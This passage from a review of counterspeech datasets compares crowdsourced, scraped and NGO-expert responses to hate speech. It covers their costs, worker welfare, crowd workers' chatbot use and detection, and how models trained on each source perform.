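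Better pay and a smaller workload may also lead to longer responses. Ping's participants, who first read definitions and examples of effective counterspeech, wrote 41.6 words on average, twice as many as CrowdCounter's writers. The comparison is rough because the tasks differed in other ways. Some of the text may also not be the participants' own, since nearly two-thirds of them had used ChatGPT before.

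Screening also takes expert time that isn't included in the price of a response. If all 194 candidates in the CrowdCounter pilot finished it, the expert had 1,940 responses to read, more than half as many as the final dataset contains. At half a minute each, reading them would take about 16 hours.

### Why ordinary people find it hard

Ping and colleagues asked participants what discourages them from writing counterspeech. The answers included fear of exposure and retaliation, lack of time, emotional strain, and not knowing how to write an effective reply. In *Counterspeakers' Perspectives*, Mun, Buerger and colleagues (2024) interviewed 10 experienced counterspeakers and surveyed 342 social media users. They found similar barriers: a lack of resources and training, doubts about impact, and the risk of personal harm.

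Workers who write for a dataset don't post their responses, so they need not fear retaliation, but the strain and the lack of skill remain. In Ping's survey, people who reported more of these two difficulties found responses harder to write, were less satisfied with them and thought them less effective. The survey did not test whether the responses were actually worse.

Ding, Ping and colleagues (2024), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration to Support Learning in Counterspeech Writing*, examined the lack of skill more closely. They built a program that teaches people about hate speech, asks them questions about a hateful post and then helps them draft a response. Of 20 participants, 14 said they had previously been unsure where to begin, and 19 had at first struggled to recognise hate speech that contains no slurs. Eight described their first reaction to hate speech as anger or frustration.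 This helps to explain the Gab and Reddit responses, because someone who doesn't know where to begin can still object to an offensive word, which is much easier than answering an insinuation.

After the guided questions, 16 of the 20 participants said they were responding more thoughtfully. There was no comparison group, and participants reported this to the program's developers straight afterwards. Still, such training would not be expensive. The whole procedure took 41 minutes on average, so giving it to 44 writers at $12 an hour would cost about $360, roughly what all of CrowdCounter's responses seem to have cost. A project that needs purely human text would want to leave out the final stage, in which an AI assistant rewrites parts of the draft.

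### Protecting the workers

Crowd workers also have to read the hate speech. Qian and colleagues obtained approval from an ethics board, warned workers about the content and told them they could stop at any time. Three people read each conversation, so if the work was evenly spread, each worker read about 180 comments, some 64 of them hateful. Some workers almost certainly read far more, because the work is unlikely to have been evenly spread. Workers could also lose money by stopping, because Mechanical Turk normally pays only for assignments that workers submit. Someone who gave up after four of the five conversations in an assignment would have lost the pay for all of them.

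CrowdCounter's smaller group wrote 78 responses each on average. Its task page carried a warning about racist, sexist and homophobic language, but a single warning gives little protection to people who return to the same task many times. Schmidt and Koch warned their volunteers during recruitment and again before each phase, and gave them someone to contact if the material distressed them. A paid project could do the same, set shorter tasks, pay for unfinished ones and limit how many posts one person answers. The limit would also improve the dataset by keeping one person's habits from spreading through hundreds of responses.

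### Workers who use chatbots

A worker who finds the task distressing or difficult can now ask a chatbot to do it. Ping's participants were more willing to use ChatGPT for counterspeech if they doubted their ability to write it well, so the people who most need help may be the most likely to hand the task over. The Gab and Reddit responses predate ChatGPT, but CrowdCounter appeared in 2024, and fluent chatbot text would easily pass its length and grammar checks.

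Estimates of how many crowd workers use language models vary. *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West, 2023) estimated that 33–46% of the Mechanical Turk workers asked to summarise research abstracts had used one. *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023) put the figure at around 30% for the same kind of task on Prolific.

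In July and August 2025, Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, gave a five-minute survey about drones to workers on Prolific and Mechanical Turk. They suspected 8% of the Prolific participants and 83.7% of the Mechanical Turk participants of using a language model. All participants had to have approval rates above 98%, a stricter requirement than for either counterspeech dataset. Among the Mechanical Turk participants, 40.8% had closely related internet addresses, a possible sign that some of them were working together.

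In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) measured ChatGPT use on Prolific directly. They matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 regular users with records of 712,930 Prolific tasks they had completed between December 2022 and February 2026. ChatGPT had contributed to only 1% of the submissions, although 68% of the workers had used it at least once. The researchers had no data on other chatbots, so the true share of AI-assisted submissions may be higher.

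The 1% covers every kind of study, including many that only ask people to tick boxes, so it is probably too low for counterspeech. Writing a response is more like the summarising task because it is laborious for a person and easy for a chatbot, and it is also unpleasant. None of these researchers tested a counterspeech task. ChatGPT use was also concentrated, with 5% of workers accounting for 64% of the affected submissions. In a dataset with only 44 writers, two or three heavy users could supply much of the text.

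Sehgal and colleagues also found why approval rates give so little protection. Researchers accepted and paid for 99.6% of the submissions that involved ChatGPT, including all 60 for tasks whose instructions clearly banned AI, so workers who delegate their writing can keep high approval rates.

Machine-written responses may look better than human ones when read one at a time. The summaries that Veselovsky and colleagues classified as machine-written kept more of the essential keywords from the abstracts, but they were also much more alike. Xu and Malkin likewise found that suspected machine-written answers about drones each covered more themes but were closer in meaning as a group. A reviewer who checks counterspeech for relevance and grammar would tend to approve such responses, and the dataset would lose the variety the team had paid for.

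### Detecting and discouraging it

The most useful evidence that a worker used a chatbot comes from how they enter their text. Xu and Malkin flagged anyone who copied at least ten words of the survey and pasted in at least ten words from elsewhere, anyone who pasted text as many times as there were open questions, and anyone who admitted using AI. These rules caught every case the researchers had suspected after reading all the answers and records. But the researchers had no independent proof of who had used a chatbot, and the rules would miss a worker who retyped a chatbot's answer.

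Unusual questions can also help detect chatbot use. When Xu and Malkin asked participants whom they would like to have dinner with, 16 of the 46 suspected chatbot users named a scientist, compared with one of the other 153. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (2026) recommends looking for patterns across all of a person's answers as well as in single ones. This suits counterspeech collection, where each worker writes many responses, but the paper's evidence comes from answers that the researchers generated themselves.

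Fast work is a less reliable sign that a crowd worker used a language model than many researchers assume. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 155 researchers, of whom 100 had collected free text from crowd workers. Of those 100, 44 had noticed workers using language models, and 28 of the 44 cited unusually fast work as a sign. In Xu and Malkin's study, suspected users took a median of about ten minutes and the others six, although the difference was not statistically significant.

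Preventive measures reduce workers' use of language models but don't eliminate it. Veselovsky and colleagues estimated that 27.6% of workers used one when nothing discouraged them. The estimate fell to about 16% when they directly asked workers not to use one and either disabled copying and pasting or showed the text as an image. Merely asking workers to use their own words made little difference. On Prolific, none of the 50 people whom Xu and Malkin asked not to use AI were suspected of using it, compared with four of the 50 who weren't asked. That difference could be due to chance.

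Disabling paste has drawbacks. When Xu and Malkin tried it on Mechanical Turk, they still suspected at least 27.5% of participants of using a chatbot, and 29.4% gave useless answers, such as "yes" to an open question. It also prevents researchers from recording when workers paste text, which is the best evidence of chatbot use. For counterspeech, it therefore seems better to leave paste enabled and record it, with the workers' consent, and to choose the platform carefully. A team could also ask workers to say when they have used a chatbot and promise that the answer won't affect their pay. Some will still hide it, since only 11 of the 31 workers whom Veselovsky's team had caught by its strictest tests admitted it.

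The team also has to decide in advance what to do with suspicious responses. Of the 44 researchers who had noticed the problem, 57% excluded the affected data, 14% kept it without treating it differently, and 39% rejected the workers' submissions. Rejection lowers a worker's approval rate and can make them lose future jobs, which is a heavy penalty when the evidence is a writing style or a pasted paragraph. Xu and Malkin paid all their workers regardless of suspicion. A counterspeech project can do the same and leave doubtful responses out of the training data if it budgets for extra responses.

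## Commissioning responses from trained operators

Trained operators already know how to answer hate speech, so a project that works with them needn't screen candidates or teach the guidelines, but it does need an organisation willing to lend its operators. The best-known dataset of this kind is CONAN, for which Chung and colleagues worked with Stop Hate UK, the Collectif Contre l'Islamophobie en France and the Italian section of Amnesty International. The operators wrote in English, French and Italian, and every hateful text they answered was about Muslims.

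### How the operators worked

For each language, two trainers from the NGO wrote about 50 short hateful texts that covered the usual arguments against Islam. The operators then met at the NGO's premises and filled in an online form, which asked for their age, gender and education but not their names. One version of the form showed them the trainers' texts, and another let them write both the hateful text and the response. They could give up to five responses to each text.

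Operators followed their NGO's usual guidelines, which resemble those of Get the Trolls Out. The researchers also told them to trust their intuition and not over-think, because they wanted many varied examples and believed that a model would learn little from a few perfect ones. Even so, few of the English responses were very short. When Chung's team reused CONAN two years later, they removed responses of fewer than ten words as too generic, which eliminated only 31 of the 1,288 that operators had written in English. French operators wrote more briefly, averaging 14 words against about 21 in English and Italian.

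There were nine sessions, three in each language, usually with around 20 operators. Each lasted about three hours because operators in a pilot could no longer write effective responses after that. Three hours of writing a day is probably a sensible limit for similar projects.

### What the work took in hours

Chung and colleagues report that 4,078 pairs took more than 500 hours of operators' time, at about eight minutes per response. These figures are consistent, since 4,078 responses at eight minutes each take 544 hours, and nine three-hour sessions with 20 operators take 540. The match doesn't independently confirm the estimate, because the researchers may have calculated the eight minutes by dividing the session time by the number of responses. If so, the eight minutes include the introductory talk, any breaks and the time some operators spent writing hateful texts.

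At that rate, one operator produces about 23 responses in a session, and 1,000 responses take about 133 hours of operator time. The sessions had roughly 180 places, filled by at least 111 operators, so some people probably came more than once. The 133 hours exclude the work of the trainers, who wrote the hateful texts and later checked the additions to the dataset.

Three hired annotators without special training in counterspeech then spent about 200 hours enlarging and labelling the dataset. They wrote two paraphrases of each hateful text and paired them with the responses to the original, which tripled the number of pairs. They also translated the French and Italian pairs into English.

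| | English | French | Italian | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs with a response written by an operator | 1,288 | 1,719 | 1,071 | 4,078 |
| Pairs added by paraphrasing the hateful text | 2,576 | 3,438 | 2,142 | 8,156 |
| Pairs translated from French and Italian | 2,790 | – | – | 2,790 |
| All pairs | 6,654 | 5,157 | 3,213 | 15,024 |
| Different hateful texts before paraphrasing | 136 | 50 | 62 | 248 |
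| Average responses per hateful text | 9.5 | 34.4 | 17.3 | 16.4 |

About 500 paraphrases therefore account for more than half of the 15,024 pairs, and operators wrote only 4,078 responses. Later counts are slightly lower. Bonaldi and colleagues list 14,988 pairs in their 2024 survey, the number that would remain if someone had removed nine French or Italian responses, each of which appears four times (with the original text, with two paraphrases and in translation).

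The paraphrased pairs are reasonably good. Annotators judged that the response clearly belonged with the hateful text in 74% of 50 paraphrased pairs, 85% of 20 original pairs and 4% of 50 random pairings. The gap between 85% and 74% could easily be due to chance, since the test included only 20 original pairs. The paraphrases also helped a simple retrieval system choose replies to real tweets.

But paraphrases can also put the same responses in the training and test data, as happened in Tekiroğlu and colleagues' experiment. In Chung, Tekiroğlu and Guerini (2021), *Towards Knowledge-Grounded Counter Narrative Generation for Hate Speech*, the training set contained the original English pairs, and the test set contained paraphrases of the same hateful texts with the same responses. A small model trained from scratch shared more two-word sequences with the reference responses than a fine-tuned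 GPT-2 did (0.082 against 0.045), and the researchers noticed that it behaved almost like a system retrieving stored responses. On a scale of 1 to 5, operators rated the suitability of its answers 2.65 for anti-Muslim messages and 1.47 for messages about other groups. Researchers using CONAN can avoid this overlap by keeping each hateful text, its paraphrases and all their responses on the same side of the split.

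### What the operators wrote

Two annotators per language labelled each response by type. The table gives each type's share of all the labels.

| Type | English | French | Italian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presenting facts | 38% | 37% | 47% |
| Denouncing | 19% | 18% | 13% |
| Pointing out hypocrisy or contradiction | 16% | 14% | 10% |
| Counter-question | 12% | 11% | 16% |
| Humour | 8% | 6% | 5% |
| Positive tone | 6% | 5% | 7% |
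| Affiliation | 1% | 4% | 1% |
| Warning of consequences | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Hostile language | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Other | 0% | 4% | 1% |

These shares are approximate, because the annotators' agreement before they settled their differences was only 0.55 on a version of Cohen's kappa that allows several labels per text. More than half the responses received two labels, so the disagreement may be partly due to responses that were hard to classify rather than to careless annotation. Agreement on the topics of the hateful texts, such as terrorism or the treatment of women, was 0.92, probably because the trainers had written each text around one standard argument.

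Facts are the most common type of response in all three languages. The survey *Multilingual Hate Speech Detection and Counterspeech Generation* (2026) cites a CONAN pair in which the hateful text blames Muslims for inventing the slave trade and the response points out that slavery is much older than Islam. Operators know such facts or can look them up, but the pairs don't record where the facts came from, so a model trained on them can learn to imitate factual claims without learning to get them right. In an example from Chung and colleagues' 2021 paper, a fine-tuned GPT-2 answered a post about a Muslim invasion by stating that the UK had 16,938,000 Muslims in 2016, when the true figure was just over three million.

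Operators hardly ever used affiliation, although it received the most likes of any type in the YouTube corpus. The format may have discouraged it, since it's hard to claim common ground with a poster who doesn't exist. A response model trained on CONAN would have few examples of affiliation to learn from.

The hateful texts are much less varied than the responses. The French part has 50 of them, averaging about nine words each and using 193 different words in all. Some attracted far more responses than others, with a mean of 34 responses per text and a standard deviation of 54. A model trained on this part would see many ways to answer the same few posts, but would get little training in identifying the claims in unfamiliar ones.

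Restricting the data to one target group causes a more obvious failure. Chung and colleagues gave their fine-tuned GPT-2 an antisemitic message claiming that Jews are physically different from other people. The model answered that faith doesn't make Muslims different from non-Muslims. It had picked up the target group from its training data and didn't adjust to the message. Later projects have covered more groups, starting with Multi-Target CONAN, which grew out of 880 pairs that operators wrote.

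### Whether the writer's gender matters

Chung and colleagues recorded the operators' backgrounds so that others could study whether different people write different counterspeech. Graduates wrote 95% of the English responses, and people aged 21 to 30 wrote 74%. The French and Italian writers were more mixed in age and education.

The researchers used 230 pairs written by four men and four women of similar age to test the effect of gender. Annotators were asked whether they would definitely use each response against the hateful text it was paired with. They said yes to 47% of the responses by writers of their own gender and 32% of those by the other gender. The researchers concluded that gender affects the writing even when operators follow the same guidelines.

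The difference is statistically significant, but the experiment involved only eight writers and three annotators. If two of the annotators were women and the four women writers happened to write better responses, the results would show a same-gender preference even if none existed. The finding is a good reason to recruit a mixed group of operators, but it doesn't establish how men and women differ as writers. It also shows how personal these judgements are, since annotators rejected more than half of the trained operators' responses even when the writer shared their gender.

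### Who counts as an expert

CONAN's experts are NGO operators, but the review *Can NLP Tackle Hate Speech in the Real World?* found that some researchers use "expert" for professional translators, and others for people who know about computer science or linguistics. CrowdCounter is in the last group, because its expert was a researcher. In 26 of the 74 studies reviewed, the people who labelled or evaluated counterspeech were the authors or other academics.

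The expertise of operators, linguists and translators is not interchangeable. A linguist can judge whether a response is clear and relevant but may never have dealt with what happens after posting one. A translator can make an operator's response fluent in another language while keeping its argument, but a good translation won't improve a poor response.

Two recent projects added fact-checkers, whose professional code calls for precise, non-partisan and unemotional language, whereas the NGOs' guidelines emphasize empathy. Martone, Bonaldi and Guerini (2026), in *Assisted Counterspeech Writing at the Crossroads of Hate Speech and Misinformation*, compared the two approaches on hateful messages that also contained false or misleading claims. Thirty-seven online participants rated the responses on a five-step scale. Responses in the fact-checkers' style scored 3.37 for challenging the claim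 and 1.96 for promoting empathy, while those in the NGO style scored 2.43 and 2.96. Responses that followed guidelines combining both approaches scored 3.46 and 2.91.

A language model drafted all these responses from the guidelines and supporting documents, and the experts then corrected them. The scores therefore reflect the guidelines and documents at least as much as the experts' own writing habits. Still, a team collecting replies to false claims about a minority would benefit from combined guidelines, whatever its writers' profession.

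### Expert-written sets since CONAN

Chung and colleagues (2021) tried to prevent unsupported claims by giving the writer evidence. They took 50 anti-Muslim texts from CONAN and 144 new ones expressing misogyny, antisemitism, racism or homophobia. For each text, a program extracted key phrases, searched a collection of news and Wikipedia articles, and selected the five sentences that best matched the phrases. One experienced operator then wrote a response to each text, using as much of this material as possible.

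The 194 resulting pairs were too few to train a model on, so the researchers used them for testing. For training, they attached automatically retrieved sentences to the pairs in CONAN as evidence. Three Stop Hate UK operators rated the models' answers for suitability. Training with evidence raised GPT-2's score from 2.67 to 3.02 out of 5 on anti-Muslim messages and from 2.26 to 2.51 on messages about the other groups, but the answers were still mediocre. Another model was rated by far the most informative only because it copied the evidence almost word for word, and its suitability scores were below 2.

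Other teams have extended operators' work to new languages. *Basque and Spanish Counter Narrative Generation* (2024) presents CONAN-EUS, for which professional translators corrected machine translations of CONAN. Models trained on the corrected text wrote better counterspeech than models trained on the raw translations. Adding training data in other languages improved results for Spanish and English, which are similar in structure, but worsened them for Basque, which is unrelated to either. For a language like Basque, raw machine translations and data from other languages seem to be poor substitutes for text that a competent speaker has written or corrected.

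In 2025, Bonaldi and other researchers released ML-MTCONAN-KN, a dataset covering Spanish, Basque and Italian. According to *Can NLP Tackle Hate Speech in the Real World?*, its hateful messages come from an earlier dataset, and people wrote its responses and corrected machine translations. The review lists academics and translators among the people involved, but no NGO workers. The dataset's name suggests that it is related to CONAN, but it counts as expert work only because translators took part.

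*CATCH-ME if you RAG* (Bonaldi, Martone and Guerini, 2026) presents CATCH-ME, a dataset of 2,015 invented dialogues that twelve NGO operators and eleven fact-checkers from Poland, Italy, Malta and Spain produced over about 18 months. Each dialogue alternates between someone spreading hate and misinformation and someone answering, and the dataset contains 6,149 responses in English, Italian, Maltese, Polish and Spanish. For each response that makes a factual claim, the annotators marked the supporting passages in a fact-checking article or NGO report, so a user can check the claim or train a model to work from evidence.

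More than half the dialogues (1,037) are machine translations of English ones that the experts corrected, and they also corrected many machine-written drafts. They wrote some dialogues entirely by hand, at an average of 236 seconds per turn. A hateful message and its response therefore took 7.9 minutes together, almost exactly CONAN's figure. The match is partly a coincidence, because the CATCH-ME writers also had to mark the evidence but had the relevant documents in front of them. Still, about eight minutes per pair seems a sensible planning estimate.

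The annotators corrected the language of the translated dialogues and added explanations where readers in their country wouldn't recognise something, such as PIP, a British disability benefit. The choice of topics depended on what fact-checkers had written about. About 31% of the dialogues concern migrants and 19% Muslims, but only 2% concern Jews, because the researchers preferred an uneven dataset to one padded with poorly supported responses.

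### What a partnership with an NGO takes

Marco Guerini of Fondazione Bruno Kessler, a research institute in Trento, was a co-author on all the projects described here that worked with operators, and all of them had EU support. The HATEMETER project helped fund CONAN and the 2021 paper, and the HATEDEMICS project helped fund the two from 2026. The acknowledgements in the 2026 papers list eleven partner organisations. A research group without existing partners and funding would have to find both before collecting responses.

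Even with these connections, Chung and colleagues wrote in 2021 that getting access to a pool of trained operators is "very complicated". They estimated that recording what operators searched for and read while writing could take several months, so they attached evidence to CONAN automatically.

The operators' work may be a small part of the total hours. In Martone and colleagues' project, 23 experts spent a total of 44 hours correcting 324 responses. Preparing the guidelines, supporting documents and hateful messages had already taken about five person-months. At 160 hours a month, that is about 800 hours, or 18 times as long as the experts spent. This preparation included checking 2,398 fact-checking articles by hand to find 427 that the researchers could use.

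A partnership also creates duties to the people who write the responses. For CATCH-ME, the researchers spread the work over 18 months and held a meeting every two weeks where annotators could raise problems. The partner institutions paid the annotators. The researchers reported no major difficulties and attributed this to the annotators' long experience with harmful content, so a project that recruits newly trained volunteers can't assume the same result.

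Partners may also disagree with the researchers about what to collect. *Can NLP Tackle Hate Speech in the Real World?* describes paid focus groups with five British organisations that work against gender-based violence. Some had strict policies against engaging with perpetrators and preferred to support the person under attack or inform bystanders. An organisation with such a policy could hardly supply the usual pairs of posts and responses, in which the response addresses the author of the post. Members of a young people's group insisted that any machine-generated reply should be labelled as such. It is better to learn of such objections before applying for funding.

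Many researchers work without an NGO partner. The review quotes Jones and colleagues, who wrote in 2024 that they used crowd workers because of a "lack of direct access to expert NGO operators". It also lists funding as a barrier. At most ten of the 74 studies showed signs of consulting people affected by hate speech or working against it. Nearly half the studies took their hateful messages or responses from existing datasets, and 66% of those used CONAN or one of its successors. Researchers who reuse these datasets get operators' writing, but language models may have seen it in training, which would inflate their test results.

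A team could ask an NGO for much less than CONAN required. The 194 responses in the 2021 test set came from one operator and would have taken about 26 hours at eight minutes each. In their 2024 survey, Bonaldi and colleagues suggest that when experts have very little time, trained non-experts can first pick out the material worth checking. For a first project with a new partner, operators' time is probably best spent writing a small test set, which the team can then use to judge responses from any cheaper source.

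## Comparing the three sources on the same measures

Tekiroğlu and colleagues seem to be the only researchers who have measured scraped, crowdsourced and expert-written responses side by side. They drew 100 random pairs from each of three corpora: Mathew and colleagues' scraped Twitter replies, the Reddit and Gab responses that Qian and colleagues bought from crowd workers, and the expert-written CONAN. They coded each response by type and calculated each corpus's repetition rate.

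| | Scraped (Twitter) | Crowdsourced (Reddit and Gab) | Expert-written (CONAN) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Denunciation only | 16% | 76% | 10% |
| Denunciation with another argument | 0% | 10% | 9% |
| Other arguments | 34% | 14% | 81% |
| Repetition rate | 3.16 | 4.83 | 2.72 |

The hostile row shows how much control each method gives over what people write. Twitter users answered hate however they liked, and half the sampled replies were abusive. Crowd workers were instructed to avoid hate speech and operators were trained, and neither sample contained a hostile response. A true rate of 3% could still produce no hostile responses in a sample of 100, and at that rate the 41,730 crowdsourced responses would include about 1,250 hostile ones.

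The next three rows measure variety of argument. Of the 100 crowdsourced responses, 86 denounced the post and 76 did nothing else. The 14 that didn't denounce it mostly made a simple point, such as that all religions deserve tolerance. Operators used arguments other than denunciation in 81 cases, and these were generally more complex. The scraped sample is better than its figure in the first row suggests, because 34 of the 50 replies that weren't hostile made some argument other than a denunciation. A team that removed the hostile half would still have more variety than the crowd workers supplied.

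The operators again did best and the crowd workers worst on repetition rate, which measures variety of wording. The real gap is probably wider, because the rate leaves out exact copies, which make up more than a quarter of the crowdsourced responses. *FC-CONAN* (2026), which builds on the English part of CONAN, counts 1,270 different responses there, apparently excluding translations. If so, only about 18 of the 1,288 responses that operators wrote in English were copies. CONAN also covers only one target group, which ought to make its wording more repetitive.

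### How much the coded samples can support

With 100 pairs from each corpus, the margin of error on any percentage is up to ten points, so the gap between 76% and 10% can't be due to chance. The coding is a bigger worry. Tekiroğlu and two colleagues don't report how many people coded the samples or how often the coders agreed, and all three also co-wrote the CONAN paper. Anyone who knew the corpora could have guessed where most responses came from. But it would take very biased coding to produce a gap of 66 points.

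The 50% for hostility is less certain. Mathew and colleagues found hostile language in only 28% of the same corpus, and a random sample of 100 would almost never differ from that by so much. Tekiroğlu's team may have applied a stricter standard, perhaps counting any profanity as hostility. Or they may have sampled only the pairs that were still online, since most had disappeared by 2019. Anyone scraping replies should expect to discard a large share of them, though not necessarily half.

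The corpora also differ in the targets of the hate speech. The Twitter corpus covers groups including gay people and fat people, while CONAN covers only Muslims. Mathew's team broke down their response types by target, so the table can make a closer comparison between their labels for replies to religious hate and the labels for CONAN's English responses.

| Share of labels | Twitter replies to religious hate | CONAN, English |
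|---|---|---|
| Presenting facts | 18% | 38% |
| Pointing out hypocrisy or contradiction | 15% | 16% |
| Denouncing | 8% | 19% |
| Humour | 7% | 8% |
| Hostile language | 18% | 0% |

When the topics are similar, the scraped replies look more like the experts'. Operators still presented facts twice as often, but Twitter users pointed out hypocrisy and made jokes about as often as operators did. Hostile language made up 45% of the labels on replies to hate about physical traits, so the hostile share of a scraped corpus depends heavily on which groups it covers. The two sets of labels don't match perfectly, because Mathew's team had no category for counter-questions and put 11% of these labels under "miscellaneous".

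A lack of training can't be the whole reason why 86% of the crowd workers' responses contained a denunciation, though it is a common explanation. Twitter users are mostly non-experts too, and the table shows that they denounced less than the operators did. Bonaldi and colleagues write in their 2024 survey that non-experts resort to simple strategies such as denouncing more often than experts, and cite only Tekiroğlu's comparison for this.

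The difference in tasks probably explains much of this. Qian's team searched for posts with hateful keywords and wanted a short response to each that would "hold it back", and objecting to the keyword is an obvious way to do that. Each hateful text in CONAN made an argument that operators could answer, and operators who wrote several responses to one text had to think of new points.

How people perceive and answer hate also depends on the group under attack. In *Perceiving and Countering Hate* (2024), an analysis of 1,261 responses by members of the public, participants found posts about race or sexual orientation more hateful than posts about religion. Women found it especially hard to answer posts that attacked women. In the YouTube corpus, Mathew and colleagues found more humour in replies to hate against LGBT people and more positive tone in replies to antisemitism. A corpus about one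 religion therefore can't show how operators would answer other kinds of hate.

Conformity is also hard to compare fairly because the standard comes from the NGOs. A full test would favour the operators, who had trained in the NGOs' guidelines, over the crowd workers, who had not. Tekiroğlu and colleagues rated both corpora as conforming, apparently because neither sample contained hostile responses. By that measure, a reply that merely calls a slur unacceptable conforms, although the guidelines also ask for credible evidence. Conformity also does not guarantee results, since Chung and colleagues describe research in which organised counterspeech sometimes attracted more hate.

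### What models learned from two of the corpora

Tekiroğlu and colleagues also trained models on the crowdsourced and expert-written data, but not on the scraped corpus. They fine-tuned the 345-million-parameter version of GPT-2, which was pretrained on eight million web pages. For comparison, they trained a smaller network from scratch on each dataset. They limited the crowdsourced data to conversations with a single hateful comment, so that it was clear which comment each response answered.

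They then gave each model the hateful messages from its own test set. The table shows the results, including BERTScore, which estimates how close an answer is in meaning to the stored response.

| Model | Training data | Repetition rate | Novelty | BLEU | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | Crowdsourced | 8.93 | 0.04 | 0.305 | 0.485 |
| GPT-2 | Crowdsourced | 5.89 | 0.46 | 0.270 | 0.482 |
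| From scratch | Expert-written | 4.89 | 0.10 | 0.569 | 0.457 |
| GPT-2 | Expert-written | 3.23 | 0.70 | 0.316 | 0.445 |

GPT-2 wrote less repetitive and more novel answers after training on the experts' responses than on the crowd's. The paper reports that its quality scores more than doubled, but in the paper's own results the crowd-trained model was only 1.8 times as repetitive as the expert-trained one, and the expert-trained model was only 1.5 times as novel.

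On this evidence, response models trained on more repetitive data give more repetitive answers, and the answers are more repetitive than the data. The crowdsourced corpus was 1.8 times as repetitive as CONAN, and the answers of models trained on the two corpora differed by about the same ratio, for both GPT-2 and the smaller network. GPT-2's answers were about 20% more repetitive than its training data, and the smaller network's were 80% to 85% more repetitive. The test was also harder on the expert-trained models, because their messages were paraphrases of only 136 hateful texts.

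BLEU and BERTScore, by contrast, favour the models trained from scratch, because every correct answer in the test set had already appeared twice in training. The training set contained the 1,288 English pairs from the expert data, the same responses matched with one paraphrase of each hateful text, and 2,790 translated pairs. The test set matched those 1,288 responses with the other paraphrase.

A model could score well by recognising the paraphrase and repeating a response it had memorised. The smaller network evidently did this, since a novelty of 0.10 means its typical answer was 90% similar in wording to some training response. GPT-2 wrote more of its own sentences, which lowered its BLEU score. The crowdsourced split had a milder version of this problem, because workers had pasted identical responses under different posts and some of the copies ended up in both the training and test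 sets. Comparing BLEU between the two datasets is therefore meaningless, and so is using it to choose a model on either one.

Novelty is also biased, because it depends on the most similar text in the training set. The crowdsourced set had 26,320 pairs and the expert set had 5,366, so each answer from the crowdsourced data had more chances of a close match. Some of the difference between the novelty scores of 0.46 and 0.70 must come from dataset size. The repetition rate doesn't have this problem, so it is better evidence that the expert data produced more varied answers.

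However, a model can give varied answers that are still poor. The comparison of the four models includes no human ratings, and when operators later checked the expert-trained GPT-2's unfiltered drafts, they kept or corrected only 45% of them.

The trial also undermines the paper's conclusion that only crowdsourcing can supply enough data for deep learning. GPT-2 produced more varied responses when trained on a fifth as many pairs. *FC-CONAN* cites Furman and colleagues (2023), who found that a small language model fine-tuned on a few hundred high-quality pairs can outperform larger models. Since a pretrained model has already learned the language, a team probably gains more from a few thousand varied responses than from tens of thousands of similar ones.

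### Later comparisons of two sources

*Effectiveness of Counter-Speech against Abusive Content* (Damo, Cabrio and Villata, 2025) compares CONAN with 367 replies from Albanyan and Blanco's Twitter corpus. It scores clarity, evidence, rebuttal and fairness (meaning politeness) from 1 to 3, and emotional appeal and fit with the hateful post's style as 0 or 1. CONAN averaged 1.62 across the six measures, and the tweets averaged 1.34. Clarity (2.72 against 1.96) and fairness (2.95 against 2.35) account for about four-fifths of that difference. The tweets scored higher on emotional appeal (0.45 against 0.29).

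The scores also show that most expert responses don't build a detailed case. A score of 1 for evidence means that a response offers none, so CONAN's average of 1.47 implies that at least 53% of its responses contain no evidence. By the same reasoning, its rebuttal average of 1.31 means that at least 69% don't rebut any specific part of the hateful text. The tweets did worse, with at least 93% offering no evidence and at least 82% no rebuttal. Operators also seem to write clearer and politer responses than Twitter users.

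A single annotator labelled the final dataset and could probably tell tweets from operators' responses. The 3,847 CONAN pairs must include paraphrased or translated ones, since operators wrote only 1,288 in English. Damo and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether the scores, which are meant to measure effectiveness, predict any effect on readers.

*Assessing the Human Likeness of AI-Generated Counterspeech* (Song, Mamidisetty and colleagues, 2024) compares crowdsourced and scraped responses within one platform, using responses by Qian's crowd workers and replies that Reddit users had posted. Two annotators rated 100 of each for politeness and for specificity, meaning how well the reply fitted the post. The crowd workers' responses were more polite, but their median specificity was only 2.5 out of 5, and many could have answered almost any post. Reddit users' replies ranged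 from 1 to 5 for specificity, with more of them at 4 and 5.

This supports the view that crowdsourced replies tend towards denunciation, with evidence independent of the CONAN team. It also shows an advantage of scraped replies that coding by type misses, since a reply can be of a respectable type and still ignore the post. However, the Reddit sample may make ordinary users' replies look better than they are. Song and colleagues kept a reply only if three separate classifiers all recognised it as counterspeech, which would tend to exclude vague or ambiguous replies.

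It is less certain whether readers prefer more tailored replies. In *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech* (2026), Mechanical Turk participants found one system's contextualised replies more adequate and persuasive than the baseline's, but some other systems' replies worse.

Song's team also fine-tuned Llama 2, a 2023 model from Meta, separately on several corpora and tested how easily a classifier could tell its answers from human ones. The score, where 1 means perfect separation, was 0.97 after training on CONAN, 0.92 on the crowdsourced Gab data and 0.87 on the crowdsourced Reddit data. The lower scores for the crowdsourced data are only weak evidence that it makes a model sound more like a real user. Nearly half the human responses in the test came from the same crowdsourced collection, so a model trained on that collection would naturally resemble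 them.

### Separating the writers from the task

A better-designed crowd task would change some of these conclusions. In CrowdCounter, Saha and colleagues assigned each writer a response type, and the responses were more varied in meaning than those in the older Gab and Reddit datasets. Shaming, the type closest to denunciation, applies to 803 of the 3,435 responses (23%), whereas 86% of the responses in Tekiroğlu's crowdsourced sample contained a denunciation. The CrowdCounter labels come mostly from the assignments and the writers themselves, so independent coders might count differently, but the drop is too large to be due to labelling alone.

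The improvement carried over to models trained on the data. Saha and colleagues fine-tuned four models on about 2,000 pairs from each dataset, which removes the difference in size that distorted the earlier novelty scores. All four gave more novel and varied answers after training on CrowdCounter. For Flan-T5, a small model from Google, novelty was 0.62, against 0.51 with the Gab data and 0.50 with the Reddit data. So GPT-2's repetitive answers after training on crowdsourced data reflect how Qian's team set up the task, not a limit on what crowd workers can write.

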